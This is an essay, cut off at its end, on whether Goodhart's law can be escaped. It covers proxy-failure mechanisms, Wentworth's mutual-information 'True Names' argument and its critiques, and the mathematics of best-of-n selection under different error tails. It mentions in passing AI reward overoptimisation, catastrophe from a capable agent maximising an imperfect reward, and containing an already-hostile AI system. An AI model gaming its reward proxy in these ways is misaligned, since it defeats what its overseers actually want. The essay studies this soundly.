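# Can Goodhart's law be escaped? The evidence from proxies that held up under optimisation

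## Goodhart's law and what would count as escaping it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. A school under pressure to raise its exam results may do so without educating its pupils any better. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it has spread from monetary economics to education, management and machine learning, where engineers often train a system on a score that stands in for what they want. Writers usually cite the law to explain a failure. Whether some measures have held up under heavy optimisation is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what counts as holding up.

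Goodhart coined the phrase in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the next year, credits that paper with the first reference to the law. He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was thinking of the link between the money supply and national income, which broke down after central banks began to set targets for money. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and said he had never expected anyone to use it seriously.

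Most people now quote a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. She was tightening Keith Hoskin's version of the law, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", from *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

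Goodhart's sentence concerns a relationship between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that this relationship must be real rather than a statistical fluke, but must also depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Strathern's sentence covers any measure. It also drops "tend to", so that, read literally, a single durable measure would refute it, while Goodhart's version allows exceptions. Neither sentence implies that the goal gets worse. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to get one, and that could happen even if every student had improved.

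A third reading of the law is probably the most useful here. A commenter on the online essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* suggested that the law describes the whole population of candidate measures rather than any single pair of measure and goal. On this reading, almost none of the measures that look good really are good. The commenter offered this as an intuition, without proof. If it is right, finding a measure that works does not refute the law, and the interesting questions are how anyone found it and how they know it works.

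### Goal, proxy and pressure

Suppose a head teacher wants pupils who read well. Reading ability is her goal, written G. She cannot observe it directly in hundreds of children, so she goes by the score in a yearly exam, and that score is her proxy, written M. With both on a common scale,

M = G + discrepancy,

where the discrepancy collects everything that moves the score apart from reading ability: luck, nerves, coaching, marking errors, a leaked paper. Burdett (2020), writing about examination systems, treats the danger as conditional. If an exam measures the skills that pupils need, heavy consequences for the results are not a problem, and the damage comes where cheating, error or rote learning drives the scores.

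A proxy nearly always differs somewhat from the goal it stands for. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives mundane reasons: an exam can hold only so many questions, and some of what matters about schooling shows up years after the school has to make its decisions.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly somebody selects or changes the options to raise the proxy. A head teacher who keeps the textbook with the best scores applies very little pressure after trying two textbooks and a lot after trying a thousand. Machine-learning researchers call this procedure best-of-n sampling. They draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy value. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* measures this pressure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the selected results differ from what sampling without selection would give. In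 the simplest case, where one takes the first candidate that falls inside some favoured set, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that an ordinary candidate falls there. Accepting only candidates in the top hundredth gives a divergence of about 4.6, and accepting only those in the top ten-thousandth gives about 9.2.

### Four ways for a proxy to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. It builds on Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with the example of someone who wants good basketball players and selects them by height.

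The regressional mechanism requires only noise in the scores, because picking the highest scores selects for good luck as well as ability. If ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across pupils, a pupil who scores 20 points above the average has an expected ability only 10 points above it. The top scorer is still the best choice, since a higher score goes with higher expected ability, and Garrabrant calls this mechanism by far the most benign of the four. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a proxy is the goal plus random error, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions. It is surprisingly hard to write down a model in which optimising gives a worse result than not optimising at all.

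Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. This seems right about the gap between a score and the ability behind it, but a gap is not necessarily a loss. A marking error that gave every pupil five extra points would open a gap without changing any decision. A proxy needs an error that varies little between options compared with the goal, and that has no heavy tail of extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, with a heavy enough tail, further optimisation becomes useless (the weak Goodhart effect) or harmful (the strong Goodhart effect).

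Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone checked its relationship to the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, was too tall to walk without leg braces. Sometimes a simplified formula fails because it leaves out terms that were tiny in the old data but grow large outside it. Sometimes the world follows different rules outside that range, or the instrument stops measuring correctly, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register.

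Garrabrant also gives an abstract example of this reversal. A proxy and a goal are correlated and each follows a bell curve, but only points inside a large circle are possible. If we draw points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, drawing more points improves the goal too at first. With enough draws, the selected point lies at the edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the goal is back at its average. A proxy holds up only if it keeps its relation to the goal out to the most extreme option that optimisation can reach. Otherwise its user has to settle for a high proxy value instead of the highest.

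The causal mechanism operates when somebody intervenes on the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Height and basketball skill go together, for example, but practising basketball will not make anyone taller. A teacher who alters the marks is a crude case. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler one, in which results on two tests are correlated and a teacher trains general test-taking skill. Both scores may rise, but the remaining correlation rests on other factors and is likely to be weaker. The mechanism can operate even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. A planner may understand a region's winds perfectly and then build so many windmills that the winds change. Garrabrant points out that the problem disappears when one only selects among existing options. When people do intervene, they escape the problem only if every available way of raising the proxy also raises the goal.

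The adversarial mechanism involves people who exploit the proxy for their own aims. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, can lie about their height. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Garrabrant takes this to be the main mechanism behind the original law. That fits Goodhart's own account, in which people subject to a control adjust their behaviour to meet the target. Goodhart adds that authorities have a motive to overlook the manipulation, because they want to announce a success. In a talk on educational assessment, Alison Wolf observed that people, unlike beams, react to being measured.

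Here a proxy holds up only if those who can influence it have no easier way to raise it than serving the goal, or don't want to use one. Keeping the measure secret may work against ordinary opponents. Garrabrant acknowledged that he had little else to recommend.

The mechanisms often occur together, and evidence against one is not evidence against the rest. A strong correlation between exam scores and reading in last year's data is mostly relevant to the regressional problem. It doesn't show what teachers will do once their pay depends on the scores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs validation under the "selection pressures and interventions it will guide". The same passage cautions that the mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always hurts.

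### What a claim of near-perfection has to name

The claim that exam scores are a near-perfect proxy for reading can't be tested until the goal is specified more precisely. The goal might be reading this summer or reading at thirty, and a proxy can be excellent for one and poor for the other. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal among the basic causes of bad metrics, along with the worse case where the goal is incoherent.

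It also doesn't specify what people can do. If the head teacher can only choose between textbooks, the exam may work well as a guide. The same exam with the same pupils becomes worthless if she can also buy the question paper in advance, even though last year's correlation hasn't changed.

An assessment of a proxy is also incomplete if it leaves out the strength of the optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a result in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward function brings about catastrophe, while an agent with sufficiently constrained abilities can use one to improve on the present state of affairs.

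Finally, setting the tolerance requires deciding what to measure a loss against. The demanding comparison is with what the same search would have achieved by selecting on the goal itself. The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of the size of this loss. The figures are the average shortfall in the goal, in standard deviations of the goal, from picking the best of n options by the proxy instead of by the goal.

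| Spread of the discrepancy | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the goal's | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| One tenth of the goal's | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the tighter proxy is near-perfect at both pressures and the noisier one at neither. The noisier one is still useful, because using it to pick the best of 100 gains about 1.8 standard deviations over a random choice, compared with 2.5 for picking by the goal itself. The philosophy paper *Against proxy* points out that proxies also have advantages, for instance when true values are too complicated to measure. Many real proxies are worth using but not near-perfect, which is a much higher standard.

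### Exact, bounded and conditional escape

An escape is exact when someone can prove that, over the stated options, whatever maximises the proxy also maximises the goal. The proxy can still differ from the goal, as long as no worse option scores highest on the proxy. Even the most extreme search then ends at an option that is best for the goal. However, the proof covers only the goal G that somebody wrote down, and people may have wanted something else.

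A bounded escape allows a loss but keeps it under a stated tolerance. The lower row of the table is an example at the two pressures shown, if the discrepancy follows a narrow bell curve. A bounded escape depends on assumptions of this kind, which are hardest to check at the extremes, where there are few observations.

Experience can show only a conditional escape, in which people optimised a proxy and a separate measurement showed that the goal improved with it, at that level of pressure and in that setting. The separate measurement is necessary because a record of the proxy alone looks the same whether or not the goal improved. The result may stop holding when the pressure rises or when people discover an option that nobody had tried. But conditional results can cover goals that people care about and that no one knows how to write as a formula, so a good one may be more useful in practice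 than an exact result about something narrow.

### The measure that is the goal by definition

Anyone can escape Goodhart's law by declaring that the goal is whatever the proxy measures, since the discrepancy between the two is then zero under any optimisation pressure. For example, a metal bar in France once defined the length of the metre, so the bar could not be the wrong length. Cresswell (2000) asks where the educational equivalent of that bar is kept, and remarks on how strange the question sounds.

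*Keep teaching to the test* (2018), a blog post, argues that "learning" means performance, since performance is the only way to observe learning. Even if that is right, an exam score is still a proxy for performance in general, which includes reading a contract or a bus timetable years later. The exam samples a small part of that performance on one morning in June.

A case is trivial in this sense if nobody can describe an outcome that scores high on the proxy but poorly on the goal. The exam is not trivial, because we can imagine a pupil who gets full marks but cannot follow a letter from the bank. If such an outcome can be described and a proof rules it out, the escape is exact and tells us something about the world. A case can also easily become trivial later, if people start treating the proxy as the goal. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers begin with a survey measure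 of customer satisfaction and come to treat the score as the satisfaction itself. A proxy can look flawless when the goal has been redefined to match it, so the goal has to be fixed before optimisation starts.

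## The argument from mutual information that failure is avoidable

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people can avoid Goodhart failure. The essay mainly explains why some AI safety researchers study abstract questions, such as what an agent is. Wentworth also disputes the common intuition that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will therefore break under enough optimisation. He calls this "basically wrong" and gives a counterexample from electronics.

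Suppose engineers are designing equipment that handles secrets and gives off a faint radio signal. To stop an eavesdropper from learning anything from the radio signal, they design the equipment so that it has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary later extracts information anyway, using fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four signal values, where correlation uses products of two). Wentworth says that if the engineers had instead achieved zero mutual information between the same signals, no amount of work on the radio signal would have helped the adversary.

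This is a thought experiment, so its strength depends on the mathematics. The goal is for the eavesdropper to learn nothing, and the proxy is a low value on some measure of dependence between the signal and the secret. Optimisation pressure comes from the engineers, who look for designs that pass their test, and from the adversary, who looks for whatever the test missed.

### What correlation misses

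The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation measures only the straight-line part of a relationship.

Mutual information picks up every kind of dependence. Its definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Here p(x,y) is the probability of a pair, and p(x)p(y) is the probability the pair would have if X and Y were unrelated. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) derives an equivalent form, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, and one bit of it is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Mutual information is therefore the amount of uncertainty about X that learning Y removes. It is never negative, and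 it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

Suppose the secret X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the radio leaks its square, Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The correlation is therefore exactly zero, and the equipment passes the first test. The mutual information is greater than zero, however, because Y reveals whether X is 0.

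| Secret X | Leak Y | Probability of the pair | Probability if unrelated | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.585 |

The last column averages about 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58 bits of uncertainty. An eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives a 1 can rule out 0. Her overall chance of guessing correctly rises from one in three to two in three.

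Correlation is sometimes a good test of secrecy. Krafft (2013), in *Correlation and Mutual Information*, shows that when two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, their mutual information in nats is −½ ln(1 − correlation²), so zero correlation guarantees zero information. An engineer who had only met such signals would have found correlation an exact proxy and had no warning before a design leaked the square of the secret. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism.

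If X and Y have zero mutual information, they are independent, and the adversary has nothing further to find. After you learn one of them, your belief about the other is, as *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* puts it, "just what it was before". By the data processing inequality, which *The Telephone Theorem* uses to explain how messages decay as people pass them along, nothing computed from Y can carry more information about X than Y itself does. So if Y carries no information about X, no statistic of Y does either, including fourth-order ones.

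I think this escape is more than a matter of definition, unlike the case of the metal bar that could not be the wrong length, because the goal can be stated without mentioning mutual information. The goal is that the eavesdropper should guess the secret no better with the radio signal than without it, and a theorem connects this to mutual information. So the escape is exact and not trivial, at least for the signals in the model.

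### True Names

Wentworth calls a formulation of this kind a True Name, meaning mathematics robust enough to keep working as intended under heavy optimisation. He thinks finding one is a rare skill, so most people have never seen it done and assume nobody can do it. People can also stumble on something that works before they can formalise it, as he believes they did with competitive markets for nails and the one-time pad, a simple cipher.

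The essay originally said "precise" where it now says "robust". A commenter had pointed out that precision is in one sense the opposite of generality, and that True Names seem to be general. The same commenter thought that robustness to pressure was only a consequence of whatever makes a True Name work, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and doesn't explain it. Wentworth largely agreed. This leaves a gap in the argument, because if surviving optimisation is what makes something a True Name, then it is empty to say that True Names survive optimisation. The substantial claim is that such formulations exist and that people can recognise one before optimising for it.

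Wentworth proposes an "acid test" for recognising a formula that captures a concept. It requires showing, mathematically and empirically, that systems which satisfy the formula also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information does well on the mathematical half. For example, it doesn't change when someone relabels the values of a signal, and processing cannot increase it, as one would expect of information. The empirical half matters too. A comment under the essay *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking* warns that theorists who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that their theory doesn't fit the question.

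When a reader asked for more examples, Wentworth listed temperature, heat, force, pressure, mass, electric charge, and basically anything else with standard units and measuring instruments. From mathematics he added probability, causality and continuity, among others. All of these were once vague intuitions. He described how the search might have gone for force in 1665. People already knew that heavier objects take more effort to push and that a harder push speeds things up faster. They could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but that alone gives little reason to trust the measure in new situations. The reason to trust it is that repeated experiments found that force equals mass times acceleration.

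These examples are good evidence that a definition can generalise far beyond the cases that inspired it. They are weaker evidence about Goodhart's law, since hardly anyone was trying to exploit the definition of force. A sound definition of temperature doesn't make a temperature reading a sound proxy for something else, such as illness. If a child holds a thermometer against a lamp to get a day off school, the thermometer correctly measures the temperature of its own tip, but the parent wanted to know whether the child was ill. Another commenter similarly suspected that even our best abstractions, or at least our implementations of them, fail under enough pressure.

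A successful search can also produce a robust formula for something slightly different from the original target, which would then need a new name. A commenter interested in collective values expected this to happen often, and noted that results by Condorcet, Arrow, Sen and others rule out many naive versions of that idea. The new formula could be real progress, but it may not give people what they originally wanted.

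### Whether anyone can reach or confirm zero

TLW, the most persistent critic in the discussion, objected that engineers cannot achieve zero mutual information. Two physical components near enough to influence each other will have some dependence, and there is no chance that other influences will cancel it exactly. No one could confirm by measurement that the mutual information was zero, either. TLW compared the argument to solving the halting problem by assuming a device that solves it. The halting problem is the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, which is provably impossible.

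TLW illustrated the measurement problem with two fair, independent coins. Suppose each is tossed three times and both give heads, heads, tails. The formula applied to the observed frequencies gives about 0.92 bits, the same figure as for the leaking radio above, although the true value is zero. The estimate comes out above zero whenever neither coin lands the same way three times, which happens in nine out of sixteen such experiments. More tosses shrink the error but never remove it. *Mutual information is critically dependent on prior assumptions* (Fernandes and Gloor, 2010) raises a related difficulty from biology, where the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes beforehand.

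Wentworth replied that approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere, and that Goodhart problems come from approximations that hold only in some region. This is mostly right for the radio. By Pinsker's inequality, a signal with I bits of mutual information with the secret can raise an eavesdropper's chance of guessing it by at most √(0.35 × I), so a millionth of a bit raises her chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if the equipment keeps using the same secret, she can keep listening, and a million such readings with independent noise could together carry up to a full bit. An acceptable leak therefore depends on how long she can listen.

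TLW was not satisfied, because finite samples don't yield a guaranteed approximation either. A reply in the thread pointed out that programmers routinely write software without infinite loops, even though nobody can solve the halting problem in general. Designers can likewise build a system whose leakage must be small, without being able to measure the leakage of an arbitrary system. TLW answered that programmers can read their code, while engineers know a physical object only through a limited number of observations. Another participant suggested that a sufficiently thick lead wall would reduce leakage to zero within some tolerance, but only if there were no intelligent and resourceful adversary.

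Both sides seem to have a point. Measurement alone cannot certify secrecy, but people also know a good deal about how lead absorbs radio waves. That knowledge lets them escape Goodhart's law within a tolerance that depends on the physics being right, while the exact result applies to the model. One commenter remarked that zero can still be the right target even if nobody can reach it, which seems a fair description of what the formula contributes.

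### Harmless signals that reveal the secret together

Another commenter called Wentworth's conclusion "flat out wrong" because two signals can each carry no information about a secret and still reveal it when combined. In the commenter's example, the secret is a private key, and the signals are the equipment's electricity use and its leaked radio signal.

Suppose the key is a single random bit and the electricity use reflects another, independent random bit. The radio bit is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The four possible cases are equally likely.

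| Key | Electricity | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An eavesdropper who hears a radio bit of 1 could be in the second or the third row, and the key is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so she has learned nothing about the key. She learns nothing from the electricity bit alone either. With both bits she can identify the row and read off the key, so the mutual information between the key and the pair of bits is one bit. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, uses the same arithmetic to describe the one-time pad, where it protects a message instead of exposing it.

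Whether this refutes the argument depends on how one reads Wentworth's condition, which requires zero mutual information between the radio signal and "whatever signals are passed around inside the system". The equipment meets the condition if the designer checks the internal signals one at a time, even though the secret gets out, but fails if she checks them jointly, because the key and electricity bits together determine the radio bit completely. If the radio signal had been independent of the pair, hearing it would have added nothing to what the electricity meter already revealed.

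So the joint condition survives the counterexample, while the pairwise condition is another proxy that looks perfect but fails when somebody combines two sources. But the joint condition covers only the signals the designer thought to include. It also doesn't cover what an eavesdropper might learn from the electricity meter alone.

### The channel nobody listed

A participant who found TLW's criticism important tried to restate the case for True Names so that it would survive that criticism. The participant reported that several readers of the essay were confused about how an engineer would use mutual information. The restatement separates two ways in which secure equipment can fail. Designers may have the wrong model of the equipment, for example if it vibrates in a way that reveals its operations, or if two components they treated as independent are magnetically coupled. Or they may know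 about a signal but fail to foresee what an adversary could do with it, as with the radio and its fourth-order statistics.

A True Name removes errors of analysis but not errors of modelling. If the designers have described a signal correctly, a proof that it carries no information rules out every method of exploiting it, including methods that nobody has invented. The proof does not cover a vibration that the description left out. The formula may still help people notice such omissions. For instance, an engineer who has just made an adding circuit more complicated might ask whether its uneven behaviour now leaks information about its inputs into another part of the system.

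The participant conceded that the remaining gap could be wide enough for a human adversary to exploit. On this view, the strategy is "kind of sunk" if True Names were supposed to produce systems that withstand unlimited optimisation. The more modest defence of True Names is that any argument for a system's safety has to cover a huge number of considerations, and nobody could make a sound one without concepts that compress those considerations.

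A reply accepted most of this and added that a proof from stated assumptions rules out large classes of unknown problems at once. If equipment that was supposed to be silent leaks, one of the assumptions must be false, and the engineers know to look for it. A correlation test helps them much less, because equipment can leak even when the test has worked exactly as designed.

### One example or many

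TLW objected mostly to the example of keeping secrets from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper is an opponent who will use any flaw, and TLW compared this to trying to contain an AI system that is already hostile. Another commenter replied that the aim was to build systems that help to keep a plan on course, so an opponent would not be looking for every tiny flaw. A proxy with small errors might then be good enough. This commenter admitted that Wentworth had given no argument for why guessing True Names should work for AI alignment.

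That commenter also asked why anyone would judge whether Goodhart's law can be escaped from a single example, whether it succeeds or fails. The better test would be to look at a range of cases, and to accept Wentworth's point if and only if some of them contain "effectively perfect proxies". The word "effectively" allows for the physical tolerances TLW had insisted on. One good case would show that escape is possible, but it would take many more to show how often people manage it and for what kinds of goal.

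## Mathematical results on how close a proxy must be

If a proxy's error is small for every option, the loss in the goal is small however hard anyone optimises the proxy. The loss can be very large if the error is small only on average.

### A bound that covers every option

Suppose the proxy is never more than ε away from the goal, whichever option the optimiser picks. Call the option that is best for the goal B, and the option with the highest proxy value P. Then

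G(P) ≥ M(P) − ε ≥ M(B) − ε ≥ G(B) − 2ε.

The outer steps hold because the proxy is within ε of the goal, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy value than P. Maximising the proxy therefore gives a goal value at most 2ε below the best available. For example, if the exam scores every textbook within 3 points of the reading level it really produces, a head teacher who chooses the top-scoring book gets a reading level at most 6 points below the best possible. The shortfall is nearly 6 points if the best book produces a level of 80 but scores 77, while another produces slightly more than 74 and scores slightly more than 77.

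The guarantee doesn't assume normal distributions or independence, and it holds for any number of textbooks. It holds even if publishers try to game the exam, provided that gaming cannot push any score more than 3 points off. An error common to all the books doesn't change which one the head teacher picks, so if the exam overstates every book by between 20 and 22 points, the chosen book is at most 2 points worse than the best one.

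The hard part is making sure the bound covers every option. A comment under *Constructing Goodhart* gives an example of a proxy that is accurate in only one region. The goal is e^(−x²), which is highest at x = 0, and the proxy is the start of its Taylor series, such as 1 − x² + x⁴/2. When x is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, the two differ by less than 0.003, and maximising the proxy gives the right answer. If x can go beyond about 1.41 in either direction, maximising the proxy gives the wrong answer, because the proxy rises above its value at 0 and keeps increasing. At x = 10 the proxy is 4,901 and the goal is almost zero.

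Closeness on average gives no such guarantee. Suppose a school awards a reading prize by exam score. Reading ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each pupil's score equals their ability, except that one pupil in 1,000, regardless of ability, has seen the paper beforehand and gets full marks. The average error is 0.05 points, and the correlation between score and ability is 0.998. The top 3% of scorers have an average ability of about 97. But the top 0.1% are almost exactly the pupils who saw the paper, and their average ability is 50, so choosing them is no better than choosing pupils at random.

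In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) bound the effect of a defect confined to a proxy's highest scores. If two proxies serve the goal equally well at every rank except in the top fraction δ of scores, the results of best-of-n selection can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the goal's range. When δ is one in 1,000, this limit is about 1% for the best of 10 and 63% for the best of 1,000. A test that takes the best of 10 therefore reveals little about how good the best of 1,000 will be.

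### Errors that follow a bell curve

Without a bound on every error, the next best thing is to know how the errors are distributed. Bell curves are the friendliest common case. Let the goal have variance 1 and the discrepancy variance 0.25, both centred on zero and independent. The variances add up to 1.25 for the proxy, and the goal supplies 1/1.25, or 80%, of that. With bell curves, the expected goal is the same share of the proxy value:

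E[G | M = m] = 0.8 m.

Someone who finds an option with a proxy value of 5 should therefore expect a goal value of 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. At a proxy value of 10, the expected goal value is 8, with the same standard deviation.

The correlation between proxy and goal behaves quite differently.

| Options kept | Average goal | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.89 |
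| Top 10% | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.54 | 0.42 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.43 | 0.35 |

The correlation falls because the options that survive a strict selection have nearly the same proxy value, while their goal values remain as uncertain as before. The proxy becomes bad at ranking these options, but stricter selection still improves results on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation goes to zero "extremely slowly" in the bell-curve case.

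At a tolerance of 0.05, this proxy still isn't near-perfect. Selecting the top millionth on the goal itself would give an average of 4.95, and selecting on the proxy loses about a tenth of the possible gain at every level of selection.

### Heavy tails and the 0.99995 rule

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's more worrying results concern discrepancies with a heavy tail. Their rule of thumb is that selection can become counterproductive once one keeps a smaller fraction of options than

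√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. This expression equals the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. A correlation of 0.9 only permits keeping about the top half, and 0.99 permits the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of about 0.99995, so the error's spread has to be a hundredth of the goal's.

The rule assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a finite variance. Its main support is a model in which the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of a discrepancy beyond x falls as 1/x³. Discrepancies that exceed x then exceed it by x/2 on average. If the selector accepts only proxy values of at least 3, an option with a goal value of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2, and the accepted options of this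 kind have an average proxy value of 4. An option with a goal value of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 3, and the accepted ones average 4.5. Among accepted options, the proxy is therefore negatively correlated with the goal.

A stricter threshold also shrinks the advantage of good options. At a threshold of 3, an option with a goal value of 1 is 3.4 times as likely to pass as one with a goal value of 0, but at a threshold of 30 it is only 1.1 times as likely. Selection becomes almost random with respect to the goal, and the average goal value of the options that pass, which rose at first, falls back to where it started.

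The exponential distribution lies between the bell curve and the power law. When an exponentially distributed error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. With such errors, selecting harder on the proxy eventually stops raising the goal but doesn't lower it. If the goal is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the error averages 5 points, the average goal of the selected options levels off at 95. This is a weak Goodhart effect, but the proxy is nearly perfect for anyone who can tolerate a 5-point shortfall.

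The 0.99995 figure doesn't apply to bell-curve errors. If the error is a tenth as spread out as the goal, the rule implies stopping at the top 10%, but in the bell-curve model the goal keeps rising beyond that point. The rule can also be far too cautious when the tails are heavy. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, and the discrepancy is 256 times less spread out. The rule implies stopping at the top one in 256, but the harm starts only around the top one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaches 1, and the proxy improves as selection becomes stricter.

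Gui and colleagues state these results in a common form for goals with an upper limit and independent errors. As selection gets stronger, the goal approaches its maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, plateaus if they are exponential, and eventually returns to its average if they are heavy-tailed. The tail determines whether the goal declines, and the correlation affects how soon. They also simulated selection with up to 512 candidates, using Student's t distributions, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom rise. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the goal declined at all six correlations they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A heavy tail therefore needn't matter if selection never reaches the point where the decline begins.

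Their theorem also applies to a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For log-normal errors (errors whose logarithm follows a bell curve), numerical calculations suggested that the goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. If the goal has an upper limit, the second rise cannot last, because log-normal errors belong to the class for which the goal eventually returns to its average.

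### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that a proxy's error is independent of the true goal, which is often unrealistic. For example, a weak pupil has more to gain from a leaked exam paper than a strong one, so the error in a pupil's mark depends on the pupil's ability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two settings.

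In the first setting, goal and discrepancy jointly follow a bell curve, meaning that every weighted sum of the two does so as well. With variances of 1 and 0.25 and a covariance of c between them, the expected goal at high proxy values is about

(1 + c) / (1.25 + 2c)

times the proxy value. This gives 0.8 when c is zero, as before. It gives 0.73 when c is 0.2 and 0.94 when c is −0.2. Negative covariance helps because the proxy then understates good options, so one that scores highly anyway is likely to be very good. The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy itself. So in this model, any proxy with a positive correlation keeps improving the goal at any pressure, and dependence changes only the rate.

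This reassuring result relies on the joint bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores follow separate bell curves. The right answers score higher on average, but the wrong ones vary more. Best-of-n selection works at first, and then the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

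n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is around 3,000 candidates if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, and around 7 if it is 1.5. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that extreme selection ends at whatever level of the goal has the most widely spread errors. If that level is bad, the result is worse than choosing at random.

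A proxy can also fail when it is right on average at every level of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a goal that follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except for options within 1 of the average, where it has unbiased bell-curve noise with standard deviation 2. Very high proxy values then come almost entirely from these middling options, when the noise happens to be large and positive. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0. The limit seems to be 1, since options at the upper edge of the middle band need the least noise to reach a given proxy value. Either way, the goal stops improving while excellent options remain available.

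Optimising a proxy can do much more damage when the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal has heavy tails and its distribution depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a discrepancy that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has thicker tails for worse options. Maximising the proxy then makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second setting, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the discrepancy follows a power law, with its large values occurring where the goal is low. Selecting proxy values above 10 lowers the expected goal to about 0.01 in one version and to about 0.0001 in another where the discrepancy has a lighter tail. Models in which the discrepancy is independent of the goal would suggest the opposite, that a lighter tail does less harm, so knowing how heavy the tail is doesn't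 help much without also knowing which options are in it.

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation among the top options, which is near zero for a weak effect and negative for a strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi mainly use the expected goal, calling an effect weak if the goal stays below its maximum and strong if it falls to its minimum. They also call an effect "benign" if the goal reaches its maximum while the correlation vanishes.

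| Discrepancy | What happens to the goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Independent, exponential, limited goal | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Independent, power law, limited goal | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Thicker tails for worse options | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

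If "strong" means that further optimisation harms the goal, the power-law case is strong and the bell-curve case is neither weak nor strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses "benign" in another sense, to describe a goal with a heavier tail than the discrepancy.

### Penalties for straying from a baseline

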